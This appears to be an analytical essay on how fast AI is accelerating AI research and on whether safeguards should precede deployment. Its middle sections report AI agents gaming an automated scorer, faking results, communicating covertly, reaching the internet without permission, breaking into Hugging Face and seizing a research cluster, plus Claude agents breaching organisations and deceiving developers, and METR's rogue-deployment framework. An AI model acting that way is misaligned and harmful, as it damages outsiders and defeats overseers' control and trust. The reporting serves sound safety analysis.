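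All of this is AI-assisted research. Full recursive self-improvement does not exist yet. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

It will probably be hard to tell when AI systems have started designing their successors. Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 whose members had to stop and ask what counted. Suppose AI does all the research, while people supply the hardware and approve each step. Humans are still involved, but their approval won't restrain the AI much if they no longer understand its proposals and approve them because it argues that they are safe.

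### When a feedback loop accelerates

Even full automation would not guarantee that progress speeds up. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

Economists need a measure of software quality to work this out. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text became 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times, or once every nine months. But companies also hired many more researchers and bought many more chips over that period, so we can't tell from the trend how much progress a given amount of research produces.

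Call that return r. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software quality doubles r times. Now suppose AI takes over all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

1. Software quality doubles once whenever total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it.
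3. After each doubling, AI does research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before it.

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, but AI does it at twice the speed, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much research, so it takes 1.19 times as long even at twice the speed. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in each case.

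| Doubling of software quality | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 34 months | 60 months | 87 months |

If r is 2, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then. The formula doesn't show when, and software could improve enormously first.

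Changes can be very large even without an intelligence explosion. An r of 0.8 doesn't produce one, but software still becomes 32 times better in a little over seven years with no human researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally. They add two effects of better software: how much it helps or hinders the search for further improvements, and how much it speeds up that search by making AI more capable. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the sum is above 1. In the table's simple case, this is equivalent to r being above 1.

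They report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, improvements get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research effort. Studies of past software and AI progress also find that better software alone did not make further improvement easier fast enough to accelerate progress. AI would have to contribute enough to research to make up the difference. That contribution is hard to estimate, partly because companies don't publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns.

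### What could slow the loop

Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as better AI, but the table accounts only for better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Labour includes work by AI. If labour doubles and computing power stays the same, software progress is 1.46 times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

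That makes a big difference to the feedback loop. With r at 2, the next doubling of software still needs 1.41 times as much research, but AI now does that research only 1.46 times as fast. The doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last one, so progress barely accelerates. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take about a fifth less time than the last if computing power kept pace with AI labour, but it takes 8% longer if computing power is fixed.

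The exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody knows whether they would hold once AI labour became very abundant. Computing power could limit progress more than the equation implies, or AI might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, which would make computing power less of a constraint.

Experiments also take time. Suppose a company needs six months to make a new model, and the training run takes three of them. If the run's length is fixed, even infinitely fast researchers would only halve the cycle. More efficient software could shorten the run, but companies usually have a reason to train a stronger model instead.

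The same arithmetic applies to steps that people still do. If people do a fifth of the work, and AI does the other four-fifths ten times as fast as before, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only five. Research taste could limit progress in this way, and so could a rule that a person must review each new model before staff use it.

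Cunningham and colleagues also list shortages of data and computing power for training. They note that better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power, and that electricity and capital may limit its growth. But if AI makes a lot of money, that revenue can pay for more chips and data, which would relieve some of the shortages that research alone can't.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

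The best evidence on the current speed of progress is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The newsletter thezvi reproduces long extracts from it. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

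To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

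The result depends on including the unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because METR had newer data. The internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed, though according to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. METR also concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic has since said that it has crossed a threshold for accelerated research.

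METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess, according to Infobae, is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. The timing gives the estimate some support. Rodriguez notes that the line of test scores bends in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this evidence.

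The interviews also suggest that AI is helping with research. One researcher told METR that Anthropic found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This would help even if Claude were poor at judging which ideas are promising, because when trying an idea takes little effort, researchers can try ones they would otherwise have skipped.

The most striking productivity figure, which is also the least reliable, comes from informal polls on the company's internal Slack. Staff who used the most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a productivity gain for one person is not the same as a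 gain for the company.

The polls fit the rest of the data poorly. In Greenblatt's equation, 12 times as much labour with the same computing power would make software progress almost four times as fast, about twice the acceleration METR found. Staff may be comparing themselves with how they would work without AI on the tasks they now use it for, some of which they would never have attempted by hand.

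"Productivity" also has several meanings here. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain means the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they work now, at everything they do, including meetings. Its author thought in April that Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached this. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, but Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

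Anthropic's redactions to the roughly 100-page report prevent outsiders from checking most of METR's reasoning. McCandlish accepted this drawback, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

METR has some independence. Donors fund it, and it accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also published its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

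### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Lifland and colleagues based their November forecasts largely on a figure derived from METR's report, that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up, and its effect multiplies with that of the other causes, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the other causes' factor is 2^0.2, or 1.15. Crediting AI with 80% of the added speed instead gives 1.8, or 1.72 if the total speed-up is the benchmark figure of 1.9, so the choice of method makes little difference.

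The inputs matter much more. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI factor of 1.2 to 2.4. If AI accounts for only half of a twofold speed-up, its factor drops to 1.4.

Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress is much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. According to Greenblatt's equation, if computing power is fixed, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 2.6 to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. Speeding up overall progress by the same factor would take an even larger increase, because some of that progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up just because staff are more productive.

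The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the pace of progress has doubled. Rodriguez explains that, on Ord's reading of the test scores, Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability, and without that jump the speed-up is only about 1.4 times. Todd had suggested something similar in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, months before METR's study. Todd reasoned that Mythos was probably about five times as large because it cost about five times as much to use, and that the company could not keep enlarging its models at that rate.

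Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were just the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This fairly answers the claim that METR misread a graph, but outsiders cannot judge how good the redacted evidence is. METR's statement about training compute also counts against Ord, though outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind that either.

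Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow period, or may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, some of the speed-up will disappear once it has caught up.

Tadepalli, an economist, checked the speed-up against public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced. However, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI once he counts the growth in computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more of this computing power.

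Greenblatt's equation makes that plausible. If labour and experimental computing power both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. AI still deserves some credit for the rest, because without it the company would have had less reason to buy the chips. METR's higher share may therefore be defensible as an explanation of the past year, but Tadepalli's is more useful for predicting the next few years, because a company can't multiply its chips as easily as it can start more copies of Claude.

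### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

In September, Cunningham of METR and his colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They calculated that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. The loop was therefore too weak, but the gain per point had been rising recently, and they do not rule out that it will soon be large enough.

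Cunningham and colleagues' estimate predates METR's report and relies on accounts from engineers, which are unreliable evidence of either fast or slow progress. They also ask what would happen if a company stopped adding staff and computing power and relied on better AI alone, whereas METR measured a company that was growing. Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and still slow down if its supply of chips stopped growing.

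Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly taking over research. His evidence doesn't cover Anthropic, and he wrote before METR published its data on that company's unreleased models. But a sharp industry-wide speed-up in research should also show up in results on such tasks.

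METR looked at whether a lack of better algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It found no significant limits. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

The acceleration in METR's index may be limited to certain abilities, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that most jobs need, and point out that the narrow ones could improve rapidly while the broad ones lag. The index can also miss real gains. According to Rodriguez, METR noted that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not started rising much faster, even as AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

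Companies could settle much of this by publishing a few more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask each company for how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides its research budget between staff, data and computing power, and what share of its technical advances AI makes. METR saw some of this material at Anthropic. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, but he has not said how much of the redacted evidence the analysis will include.

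## Why put safeguards in place before deployment rather than after harm appears?

People usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures. Car makers recall models with faulty brakes, and software companies fix the bugs that customers report. The argument for putting AI safeguards in place first is that this approach fails for some kinds of harm:

1. Some of the harms that AI systems could cause are irreversible.
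2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them.
3. A capable system may act faster than people can respond.
4. Repair afterwards therefore fails for harms that are irreversible, or that people can't stop in time.
5. So safeguards against those harms have to exist before a system is able to cause them.

The last step needs two more assumptions: that some safeguard actually works, and that it costs less than the risk it removes.

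### Which harms are irreversible?

Irreversible harm is common, and people accept some of it in exchange for useful products. Faulty brakes kill drivers, for example, yet no country bans cars until their makers have proved them harmless. The argument that irreversible harm justifies safeguards before deployment therefore works only if the first instance of the harm would be so large that nobody would accept it in order to learn from it.

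*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events in which people lose control of AI on two measures. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Wrong tax advice from a chatbot is low on both, while an engineered epidemic would be high on both. Closing the account of whoever got help from the model would not stop the infection from spreading.

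Some harms could be severe but reversible. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, told AFP that even a shutdown of a banking system would be "very, very serious", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. But engineers could probably get the banks running again. The argument for putting safeguards in place before deployment is strongest for the few harms that are both severe and persistent, though it doesn't establish how likely those harms are.

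### Can a developer take a model back?

A developer cannot control copied weights. A thief would still need a lot of expensive chips to run a frontier model, and a government might stop the thief from renting them. Blocking rentals would not help against a foreign state with its own data centres, or after a developer had published the weights and thousands of people had downloaded them.

Holding back a release does not solve this problem. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there is "a good chance" that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, the system or the techniques behind it would leak (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

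Even perfect security would only delay the risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, some of them open-source, will soon match the hacking abilities of the company's own. Recalling one model does little once others have the same abilities.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on whether AI agents can outpace the people responsible for them. It began with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have no solution.

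Agents that got stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and began exchanging unauthorised messages through a shared internal system. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents kept going because they inferred that an automated scorer would read their records and reject such answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have had full marks from the start. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

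| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents, during training | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious it was |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the shared system and caused an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing |
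| 8 July | Set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its servers | No known response |
| 13 July | Turned back towards OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | Continued inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI security alert set off an investigation |
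| 20–21 July | Activity under investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

In this case the agents acted faster than people responded. On 11 July they took about eleven hours to go from reading files on a Hugging Face server to running their own programs there, and OpenAI's alert came eight days later.

People may have been able to keep up. The first signs appeared more than six weeks before the break-in, and this test lacked the monitors that OpenAI used for much of its other work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the operators for not monitoring the agents sufficiently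 or preparing for unauthorised activity. Recorded Future sells security services, but OpenAI's own account supports this reading.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied on an assessment made when the test began, although a long task can create new risks as an agent gains new abilities. He would reassess whether the task should continue each time the agent gains one. A single approval before deployment would have the same weakness.

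Luck helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. This was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI's alert came a week later.

The damage was small. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. According to Scientific American, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing "totally normal" and said that what had changed was the models' ability.

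### What the attack does not show

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their weights off OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. We therefore learned little in July about how people would cope with a system running on hardware they could not find.

There is also no evidence that the agents were trying to take power. They researched ways to falsify their records, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain faked results, but these were small tests and the target was the automated scorer. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that the episode still followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents did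 not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over fully. Those are very large differences, though the agents' ability to coordinate and break into other systems would also be useful in a takeover.

The test also provides little evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. About 95% of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. OpenAI later reran the exercise with ChatGPT's normal set-up and found that this could reduce the tendency to compromise its infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

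Outsiders have only partly checked this account. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked. They had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They found no sign of deception in its analysis but could not rule it out.

### The other incidents of 2026

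On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones about three months after they took place. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

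In another case, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access) during testing that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places this incident at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale, along with two others involving OpenAI and Anthropic. DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*, drawing on The Guardian, adds that agents from the two companies took over a German website and used false identities to deceive software developers.

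These incidents show that safeguards which begin at release can come too late to protect outsiders. They don't establish how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use, because testers had asked many of the models to hack, often with safeguards turned off, and one would expect trouble first under those conditions.

A safety test led agents to attack Hugging Face, which complicates the call for more testing before deployment. Companies need to know what a model can do without its safeguards, but tests designed to elicit dangerous behaviour need strong isolation and live monitoring. A law that required more of these tests without also requiring isolation or monitoring could increase the risk.

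### METR's warning before July

Four months before the attack, METR had examined whether something similar could happen. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models.

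METR was looking for the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into three parts:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents are capable of.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make those deployments survive serious efforts to find and remove them, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

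The July incident fits this assessment fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they did not begin as a rogue deployment, but nobody there had approved or understood the project they later pursued. Their hacking skills gave them the means, a better score was the motive, and missing monitors gave them the opportunity. OpenAI could have removed the opportunity without making the models less capable or changing their aims.

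METR's forecast also supports acting early. A company can end a fragile rogue deployment by stopping a few processes, as suggested by how suddenly many agents ended on 12 July. A robust rogue deployment would be much harder to remove, so monitoring has to be in place before agents learn to evade it.

The companies had considerable influence on the assessment. Each could redact or anonymise its private information, and could withdraw silently before approving its use. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but the public version probably makes the companies look somewhat better than a fully independent assessment would.

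### The case for learning from use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that change society a great deal, but over decades. They reject the view of AI as something that could escape human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A company may invent a better model quickly, but it won't have much effect until people change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

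Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, spent more than two decades moving them into gradually harder conditions, because safety limited each step. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's risks, like its benefits, come from use rather than development. On this view, people will see problems while the systems are still in limited use and have time to fix them.

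Adding safeguards after harm appears has worked before. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading. Testing before deployment can also miss problems that show up in use. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's own tests. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests had partly given it the answer.

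Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. They fear that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But they say that governments "can and must" regulate new high-risk uses, and they cite the supervision of medical devices by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration as part of their evidence that adoption is slow. So they accept strict safeguards but would apply them to particular uses rather than to the model.

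One reply is that adoption may be much faster this time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of office jobs to actually doing half of them in under three years, and a 50% chance that this will take under ten. It also notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such comparisons ignore how little each person uses AI, and that a computer was far more expensive to try.

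The July incident challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's position more than the dispute over adoption does, because no customer had to adopt the research model for it to harm another company. Slow adoption can't protect outsiders from a model still in testing, and deliberate misuse needs only one adopter. But Hugging Face found the intruders, locked them out and kept operating, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

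### A biology trial with a smaller effect than feared

Biological weapons are a common example of harm that would come too suddenly for developers to learn from use. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial of how much AI helped beginners with laboratory biology. AI gave no measurable advantage on the main result. In the trial, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet.

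The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. Handling cells and equipment takes practice that text can't easily replace. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It did not test whether AI helps trained scientists, who already have the skills that beginners lack. Models have also improved considerably since then.

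The result lowers the estimated risk from those models, but an epidemic would be just as hard to reverse. Testing models before release is useful because a result like this can justify lighter safeguards for a model that gives little help. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Bengio and Irving's reply

In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio calls the year's cyber incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". His main objection to relying on repair, as he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, is that AI's abilities are still advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks. If he is right, each round of repair starts further behind, and society never gets the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

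Bengio is fairly hopeful that governments will act in time. He compares the situation with early 2020, when they took unprecedented measures once they understood the danger of Covid-19. But those governments were responding to a disease that was already spreading, so the comparison also gives reason to doubt that they will act before harm appears. In a letter that DCNews describes, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society warn that by the time the scale of the AI problem is obvious to the public, there may not be enough time to intervene.

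Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he says the figure is not precise and reflects unresolved debates about how AI will develop. He wants a pause now because he expects those debates to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Waiting for the evidence would therefore mean betting that the optimists are right.

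Irving is right that some evidence would arrive too late, since only an actual takeover attempt would show for certain whether people could stop one. But his uncertainty doesn't by itself justify a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that they are also acting under uncertainty, and that the harm from drastic measures may be hard to reverse too. Uncertainty is a better argument for safeguards that would be worth having on either view, such as monitoring a company's own agents, because what happened in July would have been a serious security failure even if AI never became much more capable.

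Critics can also point out that the warnings of 2026 came without a catastrophe, which is how learning from failure is supposed to work. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says there has been no significant damage so far, but nobody can count on this continuing. One of the July investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the attack might be the last such warning. More capable agents might hide their activity better, though this is a guess. People can learn from small failures only if those failures come before large ones and somebody notices them.

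### Which harms need safeguards first?

The argument for safeguards before deployment applies to fewer harms than its supporters sometimes suggest. The table groups harms by whether responding after they occur could work.

| Harm | What people can do afterwards | When safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or a faulty office tool | Correct or withdraw the product and compensate users | Mostly after release, with ordinary checks before |
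| Wrong decisions in medicine or other dangerous work | Withdraw the tool, though some injuries are permanent | Before each high-risk use, then continuously |
| A break-in like July's | Lock out the agents and rebuild systems, though stolen data stays stolen | Before testing with hacking tasks |
| Theft or publication of a dangerous model's weights | Nothing that reaches every copy | From the start of training |
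| An engineered epidemic | Treat and vaccinate people after many infections | Before people who might misuse the model get access |
| A system that people can't shut down | Nothing reliable | Before testing and internal use |

Hacking is the hardest harm to classify as recoverable or permanent. A company can recover from one break-in, but simultaneous attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies might do permanent damage before anyone could restore service. The same model could be used for either, depending on how many copies run and who controls them. A developer can't wait to see which happens, so it is safer to plan for the larger attack when a model has strong hacking skills. Most everyday uses of AI can still rely on the gradual correction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

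## Should rules be written against a deadline near 2029?

If some safeguards have to exist before a system can cause harm, the date by which governments and companies need to start building them depends on how early the system might plausibly arrive and how long the safeguards take to build. The most likely arrival year matters less.

### Counting back from an early date

Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and that safeguards take three years to prepare. A government that wants to be 90% sure of being ready would have to finish by the end of 2027, so it had to start by the end of 2024. If it accepts even odds of being late, it could wait until the end of 2029 to start.

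In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. But his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred, so he sees roughly a one-in-ten chance of such AI by early 2029. A government that shared his forecast and wanted to be 90% sure of being ready would have to plan for 2029, even though it expected such AI much later.

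Ord compares officials who pick the forecast they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts consider that possible too. Like Irving, Ord expects the uncertainty to last too long for waiting to help. In August he told 80,000 Hours podcast host Robert Wiblin that governments should hedge against early AI while working on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

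Three years may be too short to pass a law and start enforcing it. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, five years and four months later. With that lead time, the government in the example would have had to start in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, to be 90% sure of being ready. This comparison slightly overstates the time needed, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after the act was proposed.

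Technical safeguards also take time to develop, and nobody knows how much. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling while finishing no more than a year late. In his scenario, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, it would need 34 months, and the company could not meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the scenario shows how sensitive the schedule is to its assumptions and doesn't predict how long the work will take.

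David Dalrymple, who was running a safety programme at the British public research funder ARIA in January 2026, thinks there may not be enough time. He told The Guardian that within five years machines would probably do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). He thought science might not be able to guarantee reliable systems by then, and that it was realistic to work instead on controlling them and limiting the damage. He also expected AI to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. That forecast looks about right for well-specified programming tasks, but not for open-ended research.

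### What acting early costs

Early rules are worth having if they prevent more harm than they cause. As an inequality, act early if:

**p × L × s > C**

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe without early rules, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss the rules would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

The share s should include only what early rules would prevent and later ones would not. John McGinnis, an American legal scholar quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), wants to postpone regulation aimed at existential risks until regulators know more, because he thinks it would hold back AI's "extraordinary benefits". If later rules would work as well, s is zero and he is right. The main argument against his view is the lead-time calculation, since rules that arrive after the system may prevent very little.

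The cost C includes testing, regulators' staff and slower products, but the largest part may be the delay to AI's benefits. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, including some for diseases that no drug has treated successfully. Suppose, for illustration, that these drugs would save a million lives a year and that early rules delay all of them by a year. The delay would then lead to a million deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and the rules prevent a tenth of the risk, they would save as many lives in expectation as the delay loses when p is 0.125%.

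Delaying AI could delay medical treatments by less time than it delays AI itself. Amodei notes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in America and Europe, and he fears that AI will overload that process. If drug approval is the main source of delay, releasing a model six months late may hold up few treatments. He therefore wants medical regulators to move faster and AI regulators to become stricter.

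Economists who have quantified the trade-off usually favour giving up a lot for safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that does safety research first reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but its customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years and get nothing for the first two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and still finds it worth developing only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

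Results like these depend on a very large L, which can make almost any cost look acceptable even when p is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They explain in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the published figures are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The other terms are just as uncertain, and s could be negative if restrictions made society more fragile.

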